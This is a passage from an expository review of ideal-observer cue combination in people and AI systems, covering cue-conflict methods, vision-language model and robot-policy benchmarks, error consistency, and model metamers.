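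A conflict can also be too small to produce a measurable shift. With a conflict of 0.10, the ideal observer's average answer moves 0.02 away from the text. The average of 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.0045, so this shift is easy to detect. With a conflict of 0.01, the shift is only 0.002, less than half the standard error. Scarfe cites a recommendation that conflicts be 1 to 1.5 discrimination thresholds, and no more than 2. The thresholds in the marker example are about 0.07 for text and 0.14 for images, so a conflict of 0.10 is reasonable. Ernst and Banks used smaller conflicts of 3 and 6 mm, or roughly 0.4 and 0.8 thresholds.

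Causal inference, in this setting, means judging whether two cues share a source. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built an ideal observer that makes this judgment as well as estimating positions. It starts with a prior probability, c, that the cues share a source, and updates it when the cues arrive:

p = c × f / (c × f + (1 − c) × g)

Here f is how likely the two readings would be if they shared a source, and g is how likely they would be if they didn't. The observer then mixes the two possible answers. If the question is where the text's marker is,

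answer = p × combined estimate + (1 − p) × estimate from the text alone

The table applies this rule to the marker example when the text indicates 0.40. It assumes that the observer starts with even odds of a shared source and that unrelated markers could be anywhere on the line.

| Position in the image | Probability of a shared source | Answer if always combined | Answer with causal inference | Apparent image weight |
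|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 71% | 0.42 | 0.414 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 42% | 0.44 | 0.417 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 9% | 0.46 | 0.405 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 0.48 | 0.400 | less than 0.01 |

The image is equally reliable in every row, but its apparent weight falls almost to zero as the conflict grows. Even at a conflict of 0.50, the weight is below the ideal 0.2 because the observer isn't sure that the cues belong together. If the observer were told that both cues describe the same marker and fully believed it, the weight would stay at 0.2.

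Körding and colleagues tested the causal-inference model on 19 people, who saw a brief pattern and heard a burst of noise at the same time, each at one of five positions. Participants reported where they saw the pattern and heard the sound. Vision was much more precise than hearing, with estimated standard deviations of about 2° and 9°. If people had always combined the two, vision would have had about 95% of the weight, but the pattern pulled the perceived position of the sound much less than that. Its relative influence also shrank as the distance between the pattern and the sound grew. The model explained 97% of the variance in the responses with four fitted parameters.

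The same model explains a result from an earlier experiment, in which people also said whether the sight and sound had a common source. When they said no, they tended to place the sound farther from the visual stimulus than it really was. These were mostly trials on which noise in their hearing had shifted the perceived sound away from the visual stimulus, making the two seem unrelated. An experimenter who discarded every trial on which someone noticed a conflict would keep the trials on which noise had shifted the sound toward the visual stimulus, and so would overestimate the weight of vision.

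A large conflict can also undermine a cue when there is clearly only one object. Landy and colleagues give the example of an ellipse in an image, which people tend to see as a tilted circle. If the slightly different views from the two eyes indicate a very different tilt, the figure probably isn't a circle, and its outline is no longer a good guide to its tilt.

The cat with elephant skin is also a very large conflict, so people may name the cat partly because they discount the strange texture.

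### When the formula fails

Correlated errors change the ideal weights. If the same misunderstanding affects an observer's reading of both the text and the image, the image provides less new information than its reliability suggests. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the ideal image weight is

w = (σ_T² − ρσ_Tσ_I) / (σ_T² + σ_I² − 2ρσ_Tσ_I)

In the marker example, a correlation of 0.3 between the cues' errors lowers the image's ideal weight from 0.2 to about 0.11, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to zero. In that case, an observer who ignored the image would be ideal, but an experimenter who assumed independent errors would conclude that the observer gave it too little weight.

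Bounded scales distort measurements near their ends. Suppose the marker is at 0.95, image estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the observer reports any estimate above 1 as 1. This changes about 31% of the estimates and lowers the overall average to 0.93, an error as large as the 0.02 shift the experimenter is trying to measure. It also reduces the standard deviation to about 0.074, so the image looks more reliable than it is. Keeping the markers near the middle of the line mostly avoids this.

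Bias in how an observer reads a cue can hide that cue's weight completely. If an observer reads images 0.10 too low and the other cue is at 0.40, an image at 0.50 will seem to agree with it. The answer stays at 0.40, so the image appears to have no weight. Testing several conflicts in both directions solves this problem if the bias is constant, because the weight is then the slope of the answers against the size of the conflict. It doesn't help if the bias grows with the quantity. An observer who reads every image position as 80% of its true value will appear to give images only 80% of their actual weight. Biases may also disrupt combination itself, since cues that physically agree can seem to disagree. Negen, Slater and colleagues (2022) reported such a link in *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults*.

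Noise that enters after the observer has combined the cues distorts the predicted weights but not the measured ones. Landy and colleagues point out that this late noise also affects the single-cue tests, so both cues look less reliable than they are and the predicted weights move closer to equality. In the marker example, late noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would raise the predicted image weight from 0.20 to 0.29, so an observer who correctly used 0.20 would seem to give the image too little weight.

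Finally, the observer may use a cue that the experimenter overlooked. In an experiment discussed by Landy and colleagues, Buckley and Frisby varied the depth of ridges as indicated by surface texture and by the difference between the two eyes' views. Both cues affected the perceived depth of ridges on a computer display, but the difference between the eyes' views dominated when the ridges were real. One likely reason is that the eye's focus indicates the true shape of a real ridge but always indicates that a screen is flat. Focus may therefore have been an unintended third cue that received some of the weight.

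## Cue weights in multimodal models and robot policies

When a cue becomes less reliable, vision-language models usually give it less weight, as people do. But the shift is often smaller than the ideal observer's, many answers copy one cue exactly, and some models ignore a cue altogether. Most of the models in these experiments are smaller or older than the best available in December 2026.

### BayesBench

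Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called BayesBench and ran nine models on it, including GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. The models estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. Each task except the conversation one is presented as text, as an image, and as both together.

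An efficiency ratio measures how well a model combines the text and the image:

efficiency = error of the ideal combination / error of the model with both cues

To find the ideal combination, the researchers averaged the model's text-only and image-only answers, weighting each by its reliability. A ratio below 1 means the model did worse than this weighted average.

GPT-5 Mini was one of the most accurate models but combined cues poorly. On the path task, its error from text alone was 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range, and its error from the image alone was 20%. If the two errors are independent and unbiased, the image's ideal weight is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.20²), or about 0.25%. But the image still affected the model's answers when it had both cues. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the ideal combination, which is possible because the formula gives the best weighted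 average, and a weighted average isn't always the best way to use two inputs. Ma and colleagues found that a flexible statistical method predicted Maverick's answers better than any fixed pair of weights, which suggests that it combined the cues in a more complicated way.

The weights are uncertain because the text and image in BayesBench always agree, so researchers have to infer the weights from the model's errors. Suppose a marker is at 0.50, and a model answers 0.52 from the text alone and 0.44 from the image alone. If it answers 0.50 with both, the implied text weight is 0.75. But 0.50 is also the correct answer, so the model may have read one of the cues more accurately this time. A cue conflict avoids this ambiguity because the experimenter sets the disagreement between the cues.

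BayesBench also tests how models balance the current stimulus against a prior, meaning what they expect before they see it. Each prompt includes earlier trials and the model's answers to them, and models, like people, often pull their estimates toward the middle of the recent range. Ma and colleagues describe this with

answer = (1 − w) × stimulus + w × center of the prior

They then see how w changes under five manipulations: constant blur, gradually increasing blur, a longer history of trials, a statement of the range of earlier values, and a warning that the data are noisy. Each should make a sensible observer rely more on the prior. The Bayesian Consistency Score (BCS) adds up the results:

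BCS = Σ sₐ

where sₐ is +1 if manipulation a raises w or leaves it unchanged, −1 if it lowers w, and 0 if w ends up above 0.9, which means that the model is almost ignoring the stimulus. With five manipulations in each of three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker position | Path distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
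| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The score depends only on the direction of each change. A model whose w rises from 0.10 to 0.11 earns the same point as one whose w rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Ma and colleagues ignore the size of the change because a model that reads the stimulus accurately needs only a small adjustment. A high score therefore isn't evidence that a model adjusts by the right amount, and it doesn't measure the balance between text and image. GPT-5 Mini could have the highest total and still combine those two cues badly.

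The warning about noise also includes the sentence "You should behave like a Bayesian observer", so up to three of the 15 points can come from following that instruction rather than from the model's usual way of estimating.

People did the same tasks on a website, but only with constant blur and a longer history. The strongest models' errors were about as small as people's, or smaller. Ma and colleagues don't report the efficiency ratio or the consistency score for people, so BayesBench compares how accurate people and models are, but not how they combine cues.

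### A sentence that contradicts a ruler

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured cue weights with real conflicts. They showed six open-weight models a ruled line from 0 to 1 with a red marker, and a sentence that gave the marker's position either exactly or as a range, such as "between 0.25 and 0.55". They combined six levels of blur and noise in the image with six levels of precision in the sentence, and ran 250 trials for each of the 36 combinations. The two cues differed by up to 0.10, but the prompt stated that both described the same marker. They also ran trials with one cue at a time to measure how reliable each cue was for each model.

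The researchers calculated the image's weight for every combination, then plotted a model's 36 weights against the ideal observer's. A slope of 1 means that the model's weight changes as much as the ideal weight does, and 0.5 means half as much.

The ideal weights depend on how one interprets the sentence. Suppose the sentence gives a range of 0.25 to 0.55, and the image suggests 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A Gaussian interpretation treats the sentence as a noisy measurement centered on the midpoint, 0.40. A range of this width has a standard deviation of about 0.087, so the image gets a weight of 0.75 and the ideal answer is 0.46. A uniform interpretation treats all positions within the range as equally likely, so the sentence only rules out positions outside it, and the ideal answer is about 0.47.

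| Model | Slope, Gaussian | Slope, uniform | Slope, uniform, with no instruction to combine the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All the slopes are positive, so every model shifted its weight in the right direction. Two models appear to have shifted it by almost the ideal amount under the Gaussian interpretation, but none does under the uniform interpretation, which fits the wording of a range better. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, people's weights stayed close to the ideal as visual noise increased, but that experiment used sight and touch, and nobody has reported human weights for the ruler task.

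A slope also doesn't show whether the weights are right on average. The models' mean image weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal means ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. Some image weights were too high, though. Given a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, even though the sentence left nothing to estimate.

The models depart most clearly from the ideal observer by copying the sentence. Between 39% and 78% of their answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. Copying is correct when the sentence is exact, but only a sixth of the combinations had exact sentences. A measured image weight of 0.3 can therefore mean that a model switched between the cues, copying the sentence on 70% of trials and reading the image on the other 30%, rather than weighting both on each trial. The study of human multisensory judgments estimated a switching probability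 of about 0.2, which suggests that people switch much less, although its tasks were different.

Models can also give a cue too little weight when it becomes hard to read. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler's markings, five models gave the image a mean weight of 0.00 to 0.07, while an ideal observer would have given it 0.02 to 0.20.

Xie and Alanwar point out that the measured weights depend on the prompt. Leaving out the instruction to combine the two sources raised the slope by at least 0.15 in three of the five models they retested. Four of the six models also contain a language model from the Qwen family, and the two that don't were the worst at reading the ruler, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language model from the effect of reading the ruler poorly.

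*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested 12 models on judging the slant of a textured surface from a picture. The 400 pictures showed 200 different slants, but the models' answers clustered on a few values. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, answered exactly −45° for 301 pictures. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had the same problem, though GPT models varied their answers somewhat more. A model that answers this way has no graded estimate for a second cue to shift, so an experimenter should check its single-cue answers before trying to measure cue weights.

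### Blending evidence or choosing a side

A model may weigh both cues internally even when its most probable answer matches only one. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) therefore measured the probabilities of the answers. They collected 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a text passage that supports another, such as an image of a blue sky and a passage describing a gray one. They blurred the image and replaced words in the passage at random, using six levels of each change.

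Their measure is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the text answer's probability divided by the image answer's probability. It is positive when the model favors the text and negative when it favors the image. They predict it with

log-odds with both cues = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Here π₀ is the log-odds when the model sees only the question, e_T is how far the passage alone shifts them, and e_V is how far the image alone shifts them. These shifts already reflect reliability, because a blurred image moves the log-odds less. If the passage and image are independent evidence, an ideal observer adds the shifts, so β_T and β_V both equal 1. Any other values indicate a bias in how the model combines the evidence.

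Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights using only cases in which at most one cue was damaged. On new questions with both cues damaged, the formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in log-odds for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that always follows the more confident cue explained only 45% to 61%. This is good evidence that the models' probabilities blend the two cues. It may also explain the copying in the ruler experiment, because the researchers there recorded the most probable answer, which can stay the same while its probability changes.

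The formula also explains how a model can give images more weight and still side with the text. On questions about everyday scenes, Qwen3.5-4B had average shifts of 4.77 from the passage and −1.65 from the image, with weights of 0.48 and 0.71. Its average starting log-odds were −0.10, so the total is

0.48 × 4.77 − 0.71 × 1.65 − 0.10 ≈ 1.0

which corresponds to a probability of about 73% for the text's answer. The passages usually state their answer outright, whereas the model has to work out the image's answer. An earlier study had described vision-language models as having "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues argue that much of this preference comes from the text being stronger evidence.

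When the researchers damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out parts of the image and rewriting the passage to make it vaguer, the old weights predicted the models' preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones. Most weights were below 1, so the models typically gave evidence less influence when it was combined with other evidence than when it was alone. Many weights were closer to 1 when the researchers fitted them to averages over many questions, so the size of this effect depends on the fitting method.

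These results don't establish that the models combine cues as people do, because Barua and colleagues tested no people and fitted the weights to each model's behavior instead of deriving them from an ideal rule for combining cues. The probabilities also predict what a model will say only imperfectly. When the four models could reason before choosing an answer, their choices matched the measured preference 75% to 82% of the time, excluding cases in which the order of the options changed the choice.

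### Purple bananas and other surprises

An image can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Xie and Alanwar recolored objects in photographs, making a banana purple or a stop sign green, and asked the same six models for the color. One question named the object ("What color is the banana inside the box?") and the other called it "the object". The models gave the color in the image for 64% to 79% of the clear pictures. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09. Naming had no such effect for things without a typical color, such as cars and cups.

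As the researchers removed more of the color from the picture, the object's name gained influence relative to the evidence in the image in five of the six models. This is the direction that reliability weighting predicts. The comparison probably underestimates the effect of color knowledge, since a model can recognize a banana without being told what it is. Xie and Alanwar couldn't say how large the effect should have been, because their ideal observer mispredicted answers by up to 0.32 even for objects without a typical color, where prior knowledge should have made no difference.

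Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, ran a broader test with images such as a pirate who has an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They gave eleven open-weight models a sentence to complete and recorded whether the answer matched the image or the usual expectation. They described the results with

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × prior strength + c

where prior strength is how much the model favors the expected answer when it has no image. Both a and b were positive for all eleven models, and the effect was statistically clear for both in ten of them. In the models that take images of a fixed size, the heaviest blur lowered the image's win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong.

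However, the two terms explained only 3% to 10% of the differences in outcome on new images. Barua and colleagues' predictions were much better, partly because they measured how strongly each individual image influenced the model. Vankadaru and DuTell used the amount of blur, which is the same for an eagle that fills the frame and one that is barely visible. They also predicted only which answer won, whereas Barua and colleagues predicted how strongly a model favored one answer over the other. Vankadaru and DuTell showed that clarity matters, but didn't test whether models weigh it ideally.

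Several models shrink an image before analyzing it, which removes most of the blur or noise from a large picture. For three such models, the clarity weight was close to zero (−0.01 to 0.07) when Vankadaru and DuTell damaged the full-size image, and rose to 0.31–0.33 when they damaged it after shrinking. An experimenter who overlooked the shrinking would wrongly conclude that the models don't respond to reliability.

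Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three much newer models in November 2026.

| Model | Image wins, clear image | Image wins, heaviest blur |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% |

The three newer models followed the image more often than any of the eleven open-weight models did, whose rates ranged from 64% to 82%. Blur still reduced the image's influence in all three. The effect of the prior was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers had to estimate the prior's strength from the open-weight models because the newer models' services didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Gemini did provide some probabilities, but its own prior had no detectable effect. Nobody appears to have compared the cue weights of such recent models with an ideal observer's.

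### When one input hardly counts

A model departs most from reliability weighting when it ignores an informative input. Xie and Alanwar review several examples. In one study, three vision-language models kept many of their answers when researchers severely blurred or completely hid the image. Another study, VoxParadox, used recordings in which the voice contradicts the words, such as a young adult saying "I am an elderly adult". Twelve models that accept audio answered questions about the voice correctly 6% to 31% of the time and chose the answer suggested by the words 64% of the time.

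The neglected information is often still present inside the model. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) examined models that process video and sound together. When the two conflicted, the models tended to describe sounds that would fit the picture, even when prompted only about the audio. But their intermediate layers contained information about the real sounds, and their audio descriptions largely recovered when the researchers blocked visual information in the later layers.

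Xie and Alanwar suggest that training causes this neglect. If the words alone usually predict the right answer, a network can succeed without learning to use the voice. An ideal observer weights each cue by how reliable it is now, whereas these networks may give the most weight to whichever cue best predicted the answer during training.

### Robots that ignore instructions

Robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, offer a way to test this explanation. Xie and Alanwar used a policy called OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as moving a bowl or turning on a stove. In the LIBERO-Goal group of tasks, the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task. In the LIBERO-Object group, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the policy can identify the task from the scene alone.

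The researchers kept the scene fixed and gave the policy the instruction for another task that was possible there. In LIBERO-Goal, the policy completed the new task in 97% of trials. In LIBERO-Object, it did so in at most 1% and almost always carried out the scene's usual task instead. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference in LIBERO-Object. A single policy trained on all the groups completed the new task in 98% of LIBERO-Goal trials and 0% of LIBERO-Object trials, so the difference doesn't come from comparing separately trained policies.

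The policy can ignore the instruction without doing worse on the training data, because the arrangement of objects already identifies the task. But a person who learned these tasks would presumably understand that the instruction determines what to do, and would follow a new one. Ordinary tests don't reveal that the policy lacks this understanding, because it succeeds on them.

A second policy, π0.5, also completed 97% of the swapped tasks in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object, it completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The redundant instruction still influenced this policy, but not enough for the policy to follow it reliably. OpenVLA-OFT behaved differently, so redundancy alone doesn't determine whether a policy ignores a cue.

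*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the swapped-instruction method and found similar failures. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69% of ordinary LIBERO tasks and π0.5 in 52%. When the researchers asked for new tasks in familiar scenes, OpenVLA-OFT completed 0.4% of them and π0.5 completed 13%. Both usually carried out the old task instead. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill, since the new tasks included objects the policies had never handled. But removing the object from the old task raised the average success rate on one set of instructions from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object was also drawing the policies away from the instruction.

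Following the instruction doesn't guarantee that a policy has the intended concept either. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that policies in the π family responded to a changed instruction by reaching for the place where the named object had been during training, even if it was now somewhere else. They had linked the name to a location rather than to a movable object. This might account for some of the trials in which π0.5 completed neither task. When the instruction changed, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies returned to the place that the scene's original task required.

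Xie and Alanwar then tried to change the cue weights directly. They trained a base version of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a small colored square in the corner of every image. Each task had its own color, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. If policies learned to rely on any cue that predicts the task, training with squares should have made the policy follow the instruction less often. With an unreadable instruction, the policy trained with squares completed the task that matched the square only 7% to 8% of the time, barely more than the other policy's 3% to 6%.

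Xie and Alanwar suggest that the base model could already use instructions, so it had no need to learn a second cue. They compare this to the trouble people have naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, which happens because reading is so well practiced. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The policy may instead have had trouble learning the square because it was small, because random cropping sometimes trimmed it, or because training adjusted only a limited part of the network. The evidence linking redundant training cues to neglected instructions therefore comes from comparing groups of tasks that also differ in other ways. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge this, and note that they tested only two kinds of policy, both in simulation.

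Other training has changed which cue a model follows. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about sounds by looking at the accompanying image. In 67 of 260 conflicts between image and sound, the original model followed the image, but a repaired version and a version with further reinforcement learning both followed the sound. In another conflict, both later versions described the violin melody in the recording but still gave the answer that matched the image.

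## Shared errors and images made to expose disagreement

A cue-conflict experiment can only test cues that its designer thought of. Researchers can get around this limit by checking whether a model and a person fail on the same items. They can also use an algorithm to search for images that a model and a person, or two models, treat differently.

### Failing on the same images

Two observers who each recognize 80 of 100 images may miss the same 20 or completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring the overlap with error consistency, which is agreement between two observers on which items they get right or wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The score is a form of Cohen's kappa:

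κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here c_obs is the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong, p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the agreement expected if their errors were independent. For two observers who are each 80% accurate, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The table shows how κ depends on the number of errors they share.

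| Shared errors, out of 20 each | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the share of images on which one copies the other's result, right or wrong. For example, if both are right 80% of the time, κ would be 0.50 if the second observer copied the first on half the images and was independently right on 80% of the rest.

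A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 images and a model on 95, and the person also misses the five that the model misses. They agree on 85% of the images and would agree on 77% if their errors were unrelated, so κ is 0.35, the highest value possible at these accuracies. A model that made no errors would score 0. A more accurate model can therefore look less human just because it has fewer errors to share. Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. Even on those images, a model that is right 95% of the time can't score above 0.10.

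### From 2020 to 2026

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the conflict images from the 2018 experiment, where naming the shape counts as correct. κ averaged 0.33 between pairs of people but was only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference in accuracy. In later studies of these images, people named about 78% of the shapes and a ResNet-50 named about 14%, and two observers with those accuracies can't have a κ above 0.09. The low κ may therefore be mostly another measure of the network's preference for texture.

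Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison, because the accuracies were closer (75% for people and 54% for the average CNN). On silhouettes, networks that classified ImageNet photographs better also made more human-like errors. The CNNs agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. Two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, had a κ of 0.79 on line drawings.

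A year later, a larger study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people. The best models now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict images and blurred images, and on these sets the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12 sets, where models had overtaken people, errors did not become more human-like as accuracy rose. The limit on κ may explain part of this difference, because it rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's and falls once the model is more accurate than they are.

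The models still tended to make the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. Their evidence is that two very different networks trained on ImageNet agreed more than two networks of the same design did when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet.

Klein and colleagues reanalyzed these results with confidence intervals, which the earlier studies had left out. Even with 400 images, the interval for a single κ spans about 0.2. People still agreed with one another more than with models, but many of the differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable. A CLIP vision transformer ranked first in error consistency on Brain-Score, and any of the top ten models could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%.

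Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so it can be high even when two observers make different mistakes on the same items. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same vision-language model on a task that requires following paths through an image and reporting a sequence of eight colors. The κ between runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across models. But when two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence only 42% to 74% of the time.

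### Grouping shapes and colors

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) used error consistency to study Gestalt grouping, the way people organize separate parts into wholes. They gave 45 models four tasks: naming objects from silhouettes, picking the odd color out of three, picking the odd object out of three, and counting the groups of colored points in a chart. Only the silhouette task had both correct answers and individual human responses, so κ is available only for that task.

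The human responses came from ten people in the 2018 experiment. On the 80 silhouettes, they were right 72% of the time, and the average error consistency (κ) between two of them was 0.489. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the human level of error consistency. All four were closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest scores were between 0.54 and 0.59. The rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency across the models was only 0.38. Among the networks trained with captions, SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and came close to their level of consistency.

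Accuracy limits how high κ can go, though Athreya and Malladi argue that it leaves κ free to vary and that this mismatch is therefore not an artifact. If people average 72%, a model that is right on 90% of the silhouettes can't have a κ above 0.44, so it would fall short of the human level even if all its errors were on the images people found hardest. Some of the other 30 models may have fallen short for this reason. The set of 80 images is also far smaller than Klein and colleagues recommend, and people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, which may have caused errors that have little to do with their concepts.

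The other tasks are better evidence that human-likeness is not a single trait. The models that agreed most with people on one task were often not the ones that agreed most on another, and the rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

### Judging distance

Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, compared human and model errors in estimating distance, a continuous quantity, so they didn't have to score each answer as right or wrong. About 3,000 people estimated the distance from the camera to marked points in 652 driving scenes and 654 indoor scenes, with 16 points in each. Sensors had recorded the true distances. The researchers also collected estimates for the same points from 69 networks trained to judge depth from a single image.

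For each image, they calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part of each set of estimates that the true distances explain and correlates what is left. A high value means that the network and people place the same points too near or too far. Since a correlation ignores the overall size of the errors, a very accurate network could still score high if its small errors followed the human pattern.

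In both driving and indoor scenes, the networks with the most human-like errors had intermediate accuracy, while the most accurate networks made errors that resembled one another's more than people's. Most networks' errors correlated positively with people's, but all fell well below the agreement between two halves of the human group (0.94 for driving scenes and 0.96 indoors). Those figures compare averages over several people, so a single person would probably score lower. A network's similarity to people in driving scenes was only weakly correlated with its similarity indoors (0.28).

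These results are harder to attribute to the scoring method than the silhouette results are. They suggest that training for physical accuracy first produces some human-like biases and then, in the best networks, a different pattern of errors.

### Hearing tones in context

People's systematic misjudgments can also come from compensating for context. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words. Tone 3 usually falls from a low pitch and tone 4 from a high one, but after a syllable that ends high, speakers also start tone 3 higher, which makes it sound more like tone 4. Listeners correct for this, so they hear an ambiguous syllable as tone 3 more often after a high ending and as tone 4 more often after a low one. When they hear the syllable alone, their answers fall in between.

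In *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) looked for the same correction in two versions of wav2vec 2.0, a speech network. One version had learned from 1,000 hours of Mandarin audio without transcripts, and the other had been trained further on 178 hours with transcripts. They made about 13,700 series of syllables that changed from tone 4 to tone 3 in 14 steps, either alone or after another syllable. They chose the cue in advance, but they compared the models' whole response curves with those of listeners in an earlier experiment.

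The first test measured whether the network's representation of each syllable was closer to the tone 3 or tone 4 end of its series. The audio-only version showed no compensation at any layer. The version trained with transcripts showed small shifts, but in a different pattern from people's.

They also trained probes to read the tone from each layer. The probes' accuracy on ordinary speech rose from 82% in the early layers to as much as 99% in the later ones, and some probes responded to context roughly as people do. But on syllables heard alone, none produced the usual S-shaped curve, and those for the transcript-trained network mostly output "tone 4" regardless of pitch. So high accuracy didn't guarantee human-like judgments of ambiguous sounds. However, the probes were trained on syllables in full sentences, so testing them on isolated syllables may explain part of the failure.

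### Images that match inside a network

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a given observer treats as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both produce the same response in the eye's color sensors. Metamers are useful for studying abstractions because they reveal what information an observer discards. If one stage of a network kept only the average color of a picture, a plain yellow square could be a metamer of a banana photograph for that stage. People wouldn't call the square a banana, so the stage would be discarding information that people use.

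Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated such images for real networks. They recorded the activations, a, that a photograph produces at a chosen stage. They then put random noise through the same network, recorded its activations, a′, and calculated the mismatch:

mismatch = ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

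where ‖a‖ is the length of the list of activations treated as a vector. The optimization method, gradient descent, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch, changes all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The network itself stays fixed. Once the activations match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, so the network gives the synthetic image the same label as the photograph. The researchers kept an image only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of natural images and the label was the same.

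They made metamers for ten image-recognition networks and asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. People recognized metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the photographs. Their accuracy fell for later stages and was near chance for the last ones, although the networks classified these images as accurately as the originals. Many looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when 20 people tried to identify words in synthetic sounds.

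Networks trained without labels had the same problem. Some changes to training or design made the metamers easier to recognize, but people still found every network's late-stage metamers much harder to recognize than natural stimuli. When people couldn't recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has learned to ignore some differences particular to that network, in addition to those its task requires it to ignore. This is evidence against a strong form of the convergence claim, because the networks differed from one another, as well as from people, in what information they discarded.

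### Images that make models disagree

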